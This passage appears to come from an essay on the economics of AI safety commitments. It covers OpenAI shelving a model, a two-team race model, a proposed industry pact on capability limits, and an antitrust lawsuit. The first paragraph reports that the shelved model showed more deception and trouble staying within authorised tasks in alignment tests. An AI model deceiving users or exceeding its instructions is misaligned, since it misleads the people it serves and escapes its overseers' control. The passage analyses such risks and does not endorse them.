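The clearest recent case of a developer accepting a large cost is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The problems reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

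OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. If that counts as the replacement, customers waited two to six weeks longer for a new flagship. At g = 10, a multiplier of about 1.1 to 1.3 would produce the same delay. By this rough measure, OpenAI accepted a longer delay than gradient masking would have caused. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI could keep using the shelved model internally and learn from it. OpenAI also had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve the model, since an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The decision is therefore weaker evidence about whether developers would adopt constraints whose benefits customers wouldn't notice.

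Teams could accept such losses of capability more easily if they all faced the same limit. In the earlier race between two teams that don't know their capabilities, each team's expected payoff is 0.25 when both choose s = 0.5. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and no disaster would occur, so the expected payoff would double to 0.5. But a team that secretly dropped to s = 0.82 would raise its own payoff to 0.54 and cut the other's to 0.34. Both teams would therefore benefit from an agreement to choose complete safety, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

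Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement of this kind at the end of November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Kaplan has offered to collaborate on shared measures, despite his criticisms of perplexity. The agreement is so far only a proposal, and a company gives up far less by supporting it than by withholding a model.

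An agreement may also create legal risk. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. A company can avoid this risk by adopting a constraint on its own, but then only that company is delayed.
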